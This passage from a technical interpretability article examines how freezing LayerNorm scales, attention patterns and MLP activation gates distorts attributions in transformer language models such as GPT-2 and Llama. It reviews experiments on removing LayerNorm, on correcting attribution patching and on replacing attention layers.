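These neurons can matter a lot on particular texts, such as repeated text, which the model can predict by copying and so becomes very confident about. The researchers fed GPT-2 small 100 tokens followed by the same 100 tokens again. During the repeat, they kept one confidence neuron's activation from rising above its earlier average, and the entropy of the output (how spread out the probabilities are) fell by up to 70%. On ordinary text, the same neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right and prevents very large losses when the model is confidently wrong.

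Direct logit attribution gives this neuron a share close to zero on every token, and its virtual weights to the vocabulary would make it seem to do nothing. It can be identified from its weights only by looking for a long output vector in directions that the unembedding ignores.

### Does LayerNorm preserve directions?

One can also use the derivative of LayerNorm instead of freezing its scale. For division by length, the gradient of the output $w\cdot x/\|x\|$ is

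$$\nabla = \frac{1}{\|x\|}\left(I-\frac{xx^\top}{\|x\|^2}\right)w$$

The matrix in brackets is a projection that removes the part of $w$ along $x$. The gradient is therefore always perpendicular to $x$, so their dot product is zero, as in the first section's example. At (3, 4), with $w$ = (0, 1), the gradient is (−0.096, 0.072). The table compares the three ways of dividing the output of 0.8 between the two components that make up the state.

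| Component | Direct logit attribution | Gradient times component | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 0 | −0.29 | −0.20 |
| (0, 4) | 0.80 | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Sum | 0.80 | 0 | 0.60 |

The gradient shows the effect of (3, 0), which attribution misses, but it underestimates the effect of (0, 4), giving barely a third of the true value. Only the attributions sum to the output.

Dunefsky and Cohan (2023), in *Observable Propagation*, argue that LayerNorm can be ignored for many purposes. They start from a weighted sum of logits, such as the logit of "she" minus the logit of "he", and multiply it backwards through a model's weight matrices to get a direction in the residual stream. The larger the stream's component in that direction, the higher the logit of "she" relative to "he". Each LayerNorm on the way back could change this direction. They computed the direction for three tasks (predicting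 pronouns, telling the programming language C from Python, and predicting a politician's party), once with the gradient of LayerNorm and once ignoring LayerNorm. The cosine similarities between the two versions were 0.998, 0.999 and 0.999.

They also prove a theorem that makes this unsurprising. If $w$ is a random direction in $d$ dimensions, with $d$ at least 8, the expected angle between $w$ and the gradient of LayerNorm is less than

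$$2\arccos\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{d-1}}$$

The bound is about 5 degrees for their model, which has 512 dimensions. In a space that large, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given vector, including the residual stream, so deleting the part of $w$ that lies along the stream removes almost nothing from $w$.

The theorem is correct, but it doesn't show that the frozen scale is harmless for attribution. Suppose $w$ has a cosine of 0.05 with the stream $x$. Deleting the part of $w$ along $x$ leaves a vector whose cosine with $w$ is 0.9987, but the logit, $w\cdot x/\|x\|$, comes entirely from the deleted part. A gradient can therefore point in almost the same direction as $w$ and still have zero dot product with the stream. Ignoring LayerNorm works well for finding which direction a later layer reads, or for predicting the effect of adding a vector perpendicular to the stream. Dividing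 a logit among the components is harder, because the components sum to the stream, so they can't all be perpendicular to it.

Dunefsky and Cohan limit the claim to directions. The size of the gradient is inversely proportional to the length of the input, and on 600 pronoun prompts they found that the average length varied widely from layer to layer. In one of their experiments, the direction was also clearly more reliable than the magnitude. They scored gender bias in the occupations a model predicted after a name. Prompts with male names scored −2.9 on average and prompts with female names 5.0. They then added the gap between the male and female activations along their direction to the activation for the male name. If the model were linear and depended on this direction alone, the score would have risen to 5.0, but it reached only −0.5. Adding twice the gap brought it to 4.9. The shortfall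 may come from other heads that also read the name or from other nonlinear operations, so the experiment doesn't show that LayerNorm caused it.

### One constant for every input

So far, the frozen scale has been the one the model used on the given prompt. A description that covers all inputs requires the much stronger assumption that the scale is constant. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) tested this assumption on GPT-2 small. Earlier work had found that the scale varies little between inputs, except at the first position and at the end-of-text token, where it is much larger. This suggests replacing each scale with its average.

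Using a constant LayerNorm scale in all layers at once broke the model. The cross-entropy loss, which is higher when the model assigns less probability to the actual next token, either overflowed or stayed far above 20. Guessing uniformly among GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give a loss of 10.8.

Heimersheim then removed the scales gradually while fine-tuning the model on about 500 million tokens so that it could adapt. The resulting model had a loss of 3.00 on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, against 2.97 for a control that was fine-tuned the same way but kept its LayerNorm. On the Pile, a more varied collection, the losses were 2.90 and 2.85. Heimersheim estimates that shrinking the model from 117 to 93 million parameters would also raise the loss by about 0.05.

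### How to remove LayerNorm from a trained model

Heimersheim also coordinated a larger project. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed the division from all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Their replacement keeps the centering and the learned rescaling and constant, and swaps the scale for a number $\bar\sigma$:

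$$\text{FakeLN}(x)=\gamma\odot\frac{x-\mu(x)\mathbf 1}{\bar\sigma}+\beta$$

The replacement is affine and folds completely into the neighbouring weights. $\bar\sigma$ is the average scale over the tokens in a training batch. Because the averages drift as the model changes, Baroni and colleagues kept updating each one until they removed its LayerNorm, then held it fixed. For the two larger models, they smoothed the average over several batches.

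They removed one LayerNorm at a time and trained briefly after each removal so that the loss could recover from its jump. They started with the LayerNorms before the MLPs, from the first layer to the last, then removed those that feed the attention queries and keys, those that feed the values, and finally the one before the unembedding. Treating the values separately from the queries and keys made training more stable. In GPT-2 small, they removed 37 LayerNorms between steps 20 and 104 of a 300-step training run. In GPT-2 XL, they removed 145 between steps 50 and 722 of an 800-step run. Each step covers about half a million tokens, so GPT-2 XL used less than three times as much data as GPT-2 small, although it has 12 times as many parameters.

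An early version of this procedure worked on GPT-2 small but failed on larger models. When nothing divides by the scale any more, positions with very long vectors can produce huge gradients and ruin the training run. Baroni and colleagues therefore added a second term to the loss:

$$\mathcal L_{aux}=\lambda\;\mathbb E\left[(\sigma_{b,s}-\hat\sigma)^2\right]$$

Here $\sigma_{b,s}$ is the scale at position $s$ of text $b$, and $\hat\sigma$ is the average scale, excluding first positions and end-of-text tokens. The weight $\lambda$ was between 0.01 and 0.1. The term penalizes positions whose scale is far from the average, which trains the model to keep its scales similar before and after the division is removed. They applied it only at the final LayerNorm, since everything in the residual stream passes through it. Some training runs still failed, most often while they were removing the LayerNorms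 before the values.

The table gives the increase in loss. The control is a model that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its LayerNorm. The filtered Pile leaves out texts with tokens that never occur in OpenWebText, the dataset the models were trained on.

| Model | OpenWebText, against the control | Filtered Pile, against the original model | Filtered Pile, against the control |
|---|---|---|---|
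| GPT-2 small | +0.067 | +0.086 | +0.064 |
| GPT-2 medium | +0.025 | +0.096 | +0.063 |
| GPT-2 large | +0.014 | +0.081 | +0.009 |
| GPT-2 XL | +0.025 | +0.025 | +0.017 |

Much of the performance gap between the LayerNorm-free model and the original comes from fine-tuning on web pages, which worsens performance on other text whether or not the model has LayerNorm. For GPT-2 large, this fine-tuning accounts for nearly all of the gap. Removing LayerNorm itself worsens performance only slightly, and the effect does not grow with model size. Longer training doesn't eliminate it, however, and Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm brings a slight but lasting benefit.

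Removing LayerNorm can cause extreme losses on rare inputs. On the unfiltered Pile, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had a mean loss of 130, against 2.4 for the original, although its median loss was almost normal (1.09 against 1.01). Three of the 10,000 sequences caused the difference in means. They contained characters such as tabs and form feeds in combinations absent from the fine-tuning data, and the loss on single tokens reached 5 million. LayerNorm prevents such losses because it gives every vector the same length before the unembedding (up to a fixed rescaling), which limits how large a logit can be. Without that limit, an unfamiliar input can make the model arbitrarily confident in a wrong prediction.

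### The measured error of direct logit attribution

Baroni and colleagues used these models to measure how wrong direct logit attribution is. For every attention head in GPT-2 small they computed the attribution and the direct effect on the logit of the correct next token, over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens from the filtered Pile. They then divided the average size of the discrepancy by the average size of the direct effect:

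$$\text{error}=\frac{\sum_i|\text{DLA}_i-\text{DE}_i|}{\sum_i|\text{DE}_i|}$$

| Version of GPT-2 small | Error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 49% | 30% to 66% |
| Fine-tuned, with LayerNorm | 58% | 39% to 75% |
| Fine-tuned, without LayerNorm | 0% | 0% to 0% |

The zero is guaranteed because the two formulas are the same once the final LayerNorm is affine, so this row mainly confirms that the code is right. The intervals of the other two rows overlap too much to conclude that fine-tuning made attribution worse.

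The 49% error is an average over heads and tokens that weighs large effects more than small ones, so individual attributions can be off by more or less than half. Baroni and colleagues found that the error was not consistently proportional to the size of the effect, so no single correction factor would fix the estimates. This may be consistent with the experiment on randomly chosen neurons above, in which freezing the scale made no significant difference. That experiment measured the loss, which depends only on differences between logits, and rescaling often changes a difference less than it changes a single large logit. For the same reason, the error for logit differences, which many circuit studies use, could be smaller than 49%.

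The error is avoidable for the final LayerNorm. Subtracting a component from the stored final state, recomputing the scale, and applying the unembedding gives the component's exact direct effect without another run of the model. Direct logit attribution is less accurate, but its component shares add up to the full logit.

### What else changes without LayerNorm

Removing LayerNorm did not make attribution patching more accurate in GPT-2 small. LayerNorm was a natural suspect because attribution patching relies on gradients, and the gradient through LayerNorm is zero in the direction of the residual stream vector. Baroni and colleagues compared attribution patching with activation patching on 480 prompts of the "John and Mary" type, patching the residual stream before each layer. The average improvement per layer over the fine-tuned control was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so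 if anything the estimates got slightly worse. Baroni and colleagues infer that the other nonlinear operations cause most of the error. This agrees with Zhang and Wang, who traced the error to the layers downstream of the patch. Even a perfect treatment of LayerNorm would therefore leave attribution patching about as unreliable as before.

The models without LayerNorm were also too confident. In GPT-2 medium, average output entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53, and the average gap between predicted probabilities and actual accuracy rose from about 0.02 to 0.034. In GPT-2 XL, the gap rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

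Confidence neurons act through the LayerNorm scale, so they should have no effect in these models, and Baroni and colleagues confirmed this. In the original GPT-2 medium, setting the three strongest confidence neurons to their averages lowered the entropy by more than 3% and changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the version without LayerNorm, it changed neither. Removing LayerNorm hardly changed these neurons' weights, though. Their output vectors were still long and still pointed in directions the unembedding ignores, so someone who looked only at the weights would wrongly identify them as confidence neurons.

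Losing these neurons explains only part of the drop in performance. When Baroni and colleagues switched off the three strongest ones in the fine-tuned GPT-2 small that still had LayerNorm, its entropy matched that of the version without LayerNorm, but the two models' losses still differed by 0.06.

In the original GPT-2 medium, the vector at the first position grows to a length of about 3,600, nearly ten times the length at other positions. This helps explain why using a single constant scale broke the original model, since a divisor suited to other positions makes the input from the first position many times too large. In the model without LayerNorm, the length of the first vector stays between 300 and 500. The share of heads that give at least 30% of their attention to the first token also fell, from 55% to 45%.

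Heimersheim argued in 2024 that because a model can adjust easily to a constant scale, the common practice of freezing it probably hides little of importance. Baroni and colleagues conclude that LayerNorm cannot play a substantial role in language modelling. The experiments show that GPT-2 can predict text almost as well without LayerNorm's division, but only after fine-tuning. The original model demonstrably uses the scale to regulate its confidence. Heimersheim leaves open whether findings about a model without LayerNorm apply to the original.

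### Larger and newer models

The 49% comes from the attention heads of a single 12-layer model. It is not obvious whether the error would be lower in a larger model. It might be, because a larger model has more components and each makes up a smaller part of the residual stream, so removing any one of them hardly changes the scale.

The errors add up to about the size of the logit, however many components the stream is split into. For a small component, the direct effect is nearly equal to the gradient multiplied by the component. These products sum to zero over all the components because the gradient is perpendicular to the stream, whereas the attributions sum to the logit. Splitting the stream more finely makes each error smaller, but it also makes each effect smaller. The errors are small compared with the effects if many large positive and negative effects combine into a modest logit,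 and large if most components move the logit in the same direction. One can't tell which is the case from the number of layers.

RMSNorm divides the same way LayerNorm does, so the same error formula applies. But models such as Gemma 2 apply a second scale to the attention output, so attributing a logit to a single head requires freezing both scales.

The largest model in which any of these studies tested the role of the scale is LLaMA2 7B, from 2023, and that test covered confidence neurons, not the overall error of attribution. Baroni and colleagues name more recent models as future work. None of the four studies tested a model from 2025 or 2026, so we can't tell from them whether the error in such models is closer to 5% or to 50%. Computing the exact direct effect takes little compute, so researchers who use direct logit attribution on a new model can measure the error themselves. The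 scales inside the model are harder to check because changing one affects every later layer.

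## What is lost when attention patterns are frozen?

LayerNorm divides by one variable number at each position, and GPT-2 can learn to work without it. An attention head has a row of variable numbers at each position, one for every token up to that point, and each can be close to 0 on one text and close to 1 on another. Freezing them makes the head linear, but it also removes the computation that determined where the head attended.

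### A head with a fixed pattern

A head computes its output at position $i$ in three steps. It multiplies the stream at every position $j$ up to $i$ by a value matrix, $v_j=W_Vx_j$. It averages these value vectors, using row $i$ of the attention pattern as the weights, $r_i=\sum_j A_{ij}v_j$. Then it multiplies the average by an output matrix $W_O$. Substituting each step into the next gives

$$h(x)_i=\sum_{j\le i}A_{ij}\,W_OW_V\,x_j$$

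In the notation of Elhage and colleagues, this is $A\otimes W_OW_V$. If $A$ is constant, the head is a linear map. In the real model, however, $A$ depends on the same vectors:

$$A_{ij}=\text{softmax}_j\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j\right),\qquad W_{QK}=W_Q^\top W_K$$

The residual stream affects a head's output through the queries, keys and values. $W_Q$ turns the stream at the current position into a query, $W_K$ turns the stream at each earlier position into a key, and the dot product of query and key is the attention score, which goes through a softmax. The effect through the values is linear, and it is the only one that remains when the attention pattern is frozen.

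In a one-layer model without MLPs, the frozen heads sit between the embedding and the unembedding:

$$T=(\text{Id}\otimes W_U)\Big(\text{Id}+\sum_h A^h\otimes W_{OV}^h\Big)(\text{Id}\otimes W_E),\qquad W_{OV}=W_OW_V$$

Multiplying out the bracket gives the sum of paths from the first section, with one direct path and one per head. Each head has two tables, with a row and a column for every token in the vocabulary. The OV circuit, $W_UW_{OV}W_E$, gives the change in each output logit if the head attends fully to a given token. The QK circuit, $W_E^\top W_{QK}W_E$, gives the attention score for each pair of current and earlier tokens. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, each table has 2.5 billion entries.

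Both tables are the same for every prompt (ignoring position), and Elhage and colleagues could predict odd behaviour from them. A head that raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" must also raise "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind", because the OV circuit depends only on the earlier token and the output token, not on whether the current token is "in" or "at".

### Composition in a two-layer model

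A second attention layer adds a second bracket to the product, and multiplying out now gives

$$T=\text{Id}\otimes W_UW_E+\sum_{h}A^h\otimes\left(W_UW_{OV}^hW_E\right)+\sum_{h_1,h_2}\left(A^{h_2}A^{h_1}\right)\otimes\left(W_UW_{OV}^{h_2}W_{OV}^{h_1}W_E\right)$$

The middle sum runs over the heads of both layers. The last sum has a term for every pair of a first-layer head $h_1$ and a second-layer head $h_2$, in which $h_2$ moves information that $h_1$ has moved. Elhage and colleagues call such a pair a virtual attention head because it has its own attention pattern, $A^{h_2}A^{h_1}$, and its own OV matrix. For example, if both heads attend only to the previous token, the pair copies from two tokens back, which neither head does alone. This is composition through values, and it is a plain matrix product when the patterns are frozen.

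A first-layer head can also influence what a second-layer head attends to. Write the stream that reaches the second layer as $x_i=e_i+\Delta_i$, where $e_i$ is the token's embedding and $\Delta_i$ is what the first layer added. The second-layer score is then

$$x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j=e_i^\top W_{QK}e_j+\Delta_i^\top W_{QK}e_j+e_i^\top W_{QK}\Delta_j+\Delta_i^\top W_{QK}\Delta_j$$

The term with $\Delta_i$ alone is composition through queries, the one with $\Delta_j$ alone is composition through keys, and the last term involves both. Each is a fixed matrix applied to two vectors. But the softmax acts on the sum of the terms, so we can't write the head's output as a sum with one contribution from each term.

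Freezing attention patterns omits part of the mechanism behind the induction heads that Elhage and colleagues describe. An induction head continues a sequence that has occurred before, such as "Aunt Sally" when "Aunt" appears again. A first-layer head attends from "Sally" to the previous token and writes to the residual stream at "Sally" that this token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head's query matches the key at "Sally", so the head attends there and raises the logit of "Sally". With the patterns frozen, the path expansion contains a strong path from "Sally" through the induction head to the output. The expansion does not attribute any of this path to the previous-token head, which acted only through the key, even though the induction head would not have attended to "Sally" without it.

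Elhage and colleagues also measured how much virtual heads, the linear kind of composition, contribute to a two-layer model. They recorded all the model's attention patterns, forced the model to use them, and cut off every path that passes through two heads. This had little effect on the loss. The model's induction heads, however, depend entirely on a previous-token head through the kind of composition that freezing hides, and this composition was responsible for the model's most interesting behaviour. The researchers suspect that virtual heads matter more in larger models.

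### A worked example

Suppose a head attends to two positions with scores 2 and 0 and values 1 and 0. The softmax gives weights of 0.88 and 0.12, so the output is 0.88 · 1 + 0.12 · 0 = 0.88. Now suppose that one earlier component supplied half of the first position's value and all of its score. Removing that component lowers the value to 0.5 and the score to 0.

The frozen pattern predicts an output of 0.88 · 0.5 = 0.44. In the real head the two scores are now equal, so each position gets a weight of 0.5 and the output is 0.5 · 0.5 = 0.25. The component contributed 0.63 to the output, and the frozen pattern accounts for only 0.44 of that.

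Freezing the pattern can also overstate a component's effect. If the value at the second position is 1 instead of 0, the output starts at 1. After the component is removed, the frozen pattern predicts 0.44 + 0.12 = 0.56, but the true output is 0.25 + 0.5 = 0.75, because attention shifts from the first position to the second and copies the value there.

A gradient includes the derivative of the softmax, so it does not freeze the pattern. The table shows both methods applied to the original example, with starting scores of 2 and 10. In both rows, the first score falls to 0 and its value falls to 0.5.

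| Starting scores | Output before | True output after | Frozen pattern predicts | Gradient predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 0 | 0.88 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| 10 and 0 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The gradient is nearly right at a score of 2, but at a score of 10 the softmax is saturated and the gradient is wrong in the same way as the frozen pattern.

### Correcting the gradient for queries and keys

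*AtP* identifies saturation as one of two main reasons why attribution patching misses important components. (The other is that a component's direct effect and its effect through later layers nearly cancel, so a small error in either can hide the total.) Its remedy is to compute the softmax exactly and to use the gradient only for what comes after it. For a query at position $i$, with $M$ again standing for the score taken from the model's output, the corrected estimate is

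$$\hat\Delta=\sum_j\left(A_{ij}^{\text{patched}}-A_{ij}\right)\frac{\partial M}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

where $A^{\text{patched}}$ is the pattern that results from combining the query of the other prompt with the original keys. A key takes more work, because every later position may attend to it, so the estimate adds up the changes over all of those positions. Done naively this takes a number of operations that grows with the cube of the prompt's length, but a faster variant needs only the square. Correcting all queries and keys together costs less than two forward passes.

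In the saturated example, patching only the key lowers the score from 10 to 0 and leaves the value at 1. The output falls from 1.00 to 0.50, but the ordinary gradient predicts a fall of 0.0005. The corrected estimate multiplies the change in attention, −0.5, by the value, 1, which gives the exact change in output.

The researchers tested the correction on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In one test, the 12-billion-parameter model had to name the countries of Barcelona and Beijing. Plain attribution patching ranked many queries and keys with large true effects low, often when the patch had strongly changed the attention. Correcting the softmax removed most of these misses. Attribution patching worked well when averaged over many prompts, especially with the correction. The researchers acknowledge that the evidence covers only a few kinds of prompts, but it shows that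 the linear estimate's failures often occur where the patch changes attention.

### Why a frozen connection belongs to one prompt

Suppose an earlier component writes a direction $u$ at position $j$, and a later one reads a direction $w$ at position $i$. The strength of their connection through head $h$ is

$$A^h_{ij}\cdot\left(w^\top W_{OV}^h\,u\right)$$

We can read the factor in brackets from the weights, but we need a prompt to compute the other factor. In the first section's toy model, the other factor made the same route about seven times as strong on one input as on another.

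Some papers nevertheless call the whole product a virtual weight. *DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) applies the method to FLUX.1, a transformer that generates images from text, and freezes the attention patterns and LayerNorm scales. It computes its "virtual weight" with a backward pass through the frozen patterns, so the result holds only for one prompt at one step of image generation. Tracing the causes of a single feature takes up to 1,000 backward passes, about 40 minutes on a high-end GPU, and must be repeated for each new prompt.

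A prompt-independent version has to assume something about $A$, most simply that the pattern depends only on position. This is roughly true of a previous-token head, which one could replace with a fixed matrix, but false for any head that attends to tokens based on their content.

One could instead use the average pattern over many prompts. This fails whenever attention and value vary together:

$$\mathbb E[A_{ij}v_j]=\mathbb E[A_{ij}]\,\mathbb E[v_j]+\text{Cov}(A_{ij},v_j)$$

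Suppose that on half of prompts a head's attention weight on some position is 0.88 and the value there is 1, and on the other half the weight is 0.12 and the value is 0. The average output is 0.44, but the average weight times the average value is 0.25. The difference of 0.19 is the covariance between weight and value, which is usually large for a head that attends to a position because of what is there.

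The most cautious option is to leave out $A$ and report only the bracket. Since attention weights lie between 0 and 1, the bracket is the largest effect the connection could have on any prompt, but it doesn't show how often the actual effect comes close to that.

*Reaching Every Position Without Searching* (2026) roughly tests how much a model needs to search. The researchers replaced some of the 28 attention layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, with a sparse wiring between positions that does no searching, and trained the modified model for 2,000 steps. As a control, they trained the same layers with ordinary attention. Replacing two layers raised the loss by 0.038 bits per character relative to the control, and models with more replaced layers didn't come close to matching it. Models with up to eight replaced layers still had a slightly lower loss than the original model had before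 this training, but the control improved far more from the same training. Its loss fell from 3.67 to 3.10 bits as the number of trained layers grew, while the loss with the wiring stayed between 3.69 and 3.84. The experiment retrains the layers instead of reusing the model's own average patterns, so it doesn't measure how badly a fixed pattern would describe the original heads.

### Explaining the scores

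To find out why a head attended somewhere, one can split its score in the same way that path expansion splits the logits. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, do this with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. The field calls these directions features, and researchers label each one by the texts on which it is most active. If $f_a(i)$ is the activation of feature $a$ at position $i$ and $d_a$ its direction, the score becomes

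$$x_i^\top W_{QK}x_j=\sum_{a,b}f_a(i)\,f_b(j)\left(d_a^\top W_{QK}\,d_b\right)+\text{terms for biases and reconstruction errors}$$

The number in brackets is fixed by the weights, like a virtual weight, except that it connects a pair of features to an attention score. (In models with rotary position embeddings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position, it also varies with the distance between the tokens.)

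Kamath and colleagues applied this to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the model continues with "Sally". An analysis with frozen patterns finds a strong connection from the token "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it doesn't explain why the heads attended to that token rather than another. The feature pairs show that the heads attend to names in general and also specifically to names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers removed the feature for aunt and uncle names from only the keys at "Sally", the model went back to predicting generic aunt names.

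The clearest example is a question about the colour of a banana. The model answers "Yes" when asked whether it is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. With frozen patterns, the features that lead to the two answers receive input from much the same generic features at the word "banana", and the differences between the two inputs don't explain the different answers. Different heads carry the input in each case. One group attends to "banana" when the stated colour fits, another when it doesn't, and each group copies something different. Feature pairs explain which group attends, because the pair of yellow and banana raises the first group's attention scores and lowers the second's, while the pair of red and banana does the reverse. Strengthening a "red" feature and weakening a "yellow" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

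Kamath and colleagues also found evidence of this difference in the weights alone. The eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ are mostly positive for the heads that attend when the two match and mostly negative for those that attend when they don't. Positive eigenvalues mean, roughly, that a query scores highly with keys similar to itself. The sample is only a few heads in one model, but in these heads an input-independent property of the weights fits the behaviour of the running model.

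The method explains individual attention scores, but each attention weight also depends on the competing scores. A score of 3 gives a weight of 0.95 if the only competing score is 0, but 0.12 if the competing score is 5. Kamath and colleagues can list the feature pairs that raise or lower the score at every position, but someone still has to look through them to find out why the head did not attend elsewhere.

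Two other projects look for a smaller description of the QK side. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, identify low-dimensional features, written by earlier components, that cause a head to attend to a particular token. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* splits the joint space of queries and keys into a few interpretable parts, such as one for the category a word belongs to. Both try to explain the attention pattern, which freezing takes as given.

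### Replacing the attention layer

An attention head often does several unrelated things, and several heads may share one task, so even a correct account of a single head is hard to interpret. Researchers have therefore tried to train a substitute for the whole attention layer that has simpler parts. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues first trained a layer with many more heads than the original to produce the same outputs. Some of its heads were interpretable, but the researchers could not get the training to work well.

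Jermyn and colleagues then turned to what they call multi-token transcoders. Each feature reads from an earlier position and writes to the current one, and its attention pattern is a fixed weighted sum of the patterns of the model's own heads. These inherited patterns are the only part of the feature that depends on the prompt. Versions that allowed each feature only one head usually needed two to four times as many active features for the same error, which suggests that attention behaviours are spread over several heads. Jermyn and colleagues present these results as preliminary. They regard how attention patterns form as the core remaining problem, and note that none of their methods except the first replacement layer could explain it even in principle.

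*Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang et al., 2025) presents a working full replacement for the attention layer, called Lorsa, which computes its own attention patterns. Each Lorsa head reads one direction and writes one direction, and only the most active heads at each position contribute to the output.

| | Pythia-160M | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
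| Heads per layer in the model | 12 | 32 |
| Lorsa heads per layer | about 6,000 | about 32,000 |
| Separate QK circuits | 96 | 256 |
| Lorsa heads active per token | 64 | 128 |

For the prompt "36+62=", three Lorsa heads in Llama attend to the first number. One responds to numbers from 27 to 43, one to numbers ending in 4, 5 or 6, and one to numbers ending in 6, 7 or 8, so only 36 fits all three. About a quarter of the units Lorsa learned for Pythia-160M are spread over several of the model's original heads. In automated ratings, Lorsa heads were about as interpretable as features from sparse autoencoders, scoring better in six layer-wise comparisons, worse in three and the same in fifteen.

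Lorsa simplifies what a head moves more than where it attends. He et al. wanted one-dimensional QK circuits too, but performance dropped sharply when they shrank them, so they kept the original size and let 64 or 128 heads share each circuit. Training also rewards only matching the model's output, so a Lorsa head could reach the right output by attending to different tokens than the model does. Its QK circuit would then explain the replacement and not the model. OpenMOSS, the group behind Lorsa, has since combined it with replacements for the MLPs, and Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* lets users trace Qwen3-1.7B with both.

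*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) uses extra training to make a model's attention patterns sparse. To account for 90% of the attribution between components, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 16.1 times fewer pairs of query and key positions and 3.4 times fewer heads than the ordinary one. Freezing the patterns of such a model therefore leaves far fewer of them to explain. The patterns still differ from prompt to prompt, and findings about the retrained model may not hold for the original, as with the models trained to work without LayerNorm.

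### How often does the pattern matter?

Kamath and colleagues write that analyses with frozen attention patterns are useless for many prompts, because they leave out how the model chooses where to attend, which is the crux of the computation. They support this with examples but don't measure how often it happens. Their examples include repeating a name, picking an option in a multiple-choice question and checking a statement, all of which require the model to select something from the prompt. Tasks that depend mostly on stored knowledge may be less affected.

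Some conclusions reached with frozen attention patterns still hold when the patterns can change. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used frozen patterns to trace why Qwen-3 models write "an" before "accountant". They note that the effects they calculate are exact only for the given patterns and LayerNorm scales, and ignore how a feature changes them. They then set the features for the planned word to zero in the running model, which made the correct "an" less likely. This confirms that the features matter, but it doesn't show how much of their effect passes through the attention patterns.

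One can measure the effect of freezing attention patterns by running every intervention twice, once with the patterns frozen and once with them free. In one such comparison, Kamath and colleagues had to change the keys in roughly 3 to 10% of the model's heads to stop it from repeating "Sally". When they froze the patterns of all the other heads, changing fewer than half as many heads had the same effect. They suspect that backup heads in later layers take over, which freezing prevents.

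Observing where heads attend cannot replace such interventions. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, searched for heads whose attention patterns fit a task and then tested them by ablation, on four tasks in three models of about a billion parameters each. The procedure worked in every model, but the circuits differed between models, so a head's role in one model is weak evidence about the roles of heads in another.

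## When can an MLP be treated as linear?

An attention head's softmax makes every token compete with every other, but an MLP neuron applies its activation function to a single number. This makes it possible to linearize an MLP one neuron at a time. Write $z=W_{in}x+b_{in}$ for the neurons' inputs and $\phi$ for the activation function. The layer computes

$$\text{MLP}(x)=W_{out}\,\phi(z)+b_{out}$$

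Replacing the activation function of each neuron $n$ with a straight line, $s_nz_n+t_n$, turns the layer into

$$\text{MLP}(x)\approx W_{out}\,\text{diag}(s)\,W_{in}\,x+\text{constant}$$

The matrix in front of $x$ replaces $M$ in the first section's toy model, so a connection through an MLP is again a product of weight matrices, with one slope per neuron in the middle. The methods differ in how they choose the line. In the table, $z^*$ is the neuron's input on the prompt under study.

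| Method | Slope $s$ | Constant $t$ | What it gets right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tangent | $\phi'(z^*)$ | $\phi(z^*)-\phi'(z^*)z^*$ | Small changes around one input |
| Frozen gate | $\phi(z^*)/z^*$ | 0 | The output at one input |
| Fitted line | Least-squares slope over many inputs | Least-squares constant | The average over those inputs |

### Where the frozen gate and the tangent differ

The common activation functions all have the form $\phi(z)=g(z)\,z$, where the gate $g(z)$ is a number that determines how much of $z$ gets through. By the product rule, the slope of such a function is

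$$\phi'(z)=g(z)+z\,g'(z)$$

The tangent uses both terms. Freezing the gate keeps $g(z)$ and drops $z\,g'(z)$.

For ReLU, the gate is 1 when $z$ is positive and 0 when $z$ is negative, so $g'(z)=0$ on both sides of zero and the two methods give the same slope.

Swish, which many newer models use, multiplies its input $z$ by a smooth gate, the sigmoid $g(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. Holding the gate fixed gives a slope of $g(z)$, but Swish's derivative is $g(z)+z\,g(z)(1-g(z))$. The two slopes differ for moderate inputs and nearly agree for large positive or negative ones.

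| Input $z$ | Swish output | Frozen-gate slope | Tangent slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.97 | 0.99 | 1.03 |
| 2 | 1.76 | 0.88 | 1.09 |
| −1 | −0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| −2 | −0.24 | 0.12 | −0.09 |

At an input of −2, the tangent and the frozen gate have slopes of opposite sign. Raising the input from −2 to −1.9 lowers the true output by 0.009. The tangent predicts this almost exactly, while the frozen gate predicts a rise of 0.012. GELU, which GPT-2 uses, behaves similarly, with the normal cumulative distribution function as its gate.

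In GPT-2, a neuron's input $z$ includes a constant bias $b_{in}$, so even with the gate frozen, part of the output, $g(z^*)\,b_{in}$, can't be attributed to any earlier component. Llama and many other open models have no biases in their MLPs, so the frozen output splits completely among the components that wrote to the residual stream.

### Gated MLPs

In Llama and similar models, each MLP neuron computes $\text{Swish}(u)\cdot v$, where $u$ and $v$ are the dot products of the residual stream with two different weight vectors. If $u=2$ and $v=3$, the output is 1.76 · 3 = 5.28.

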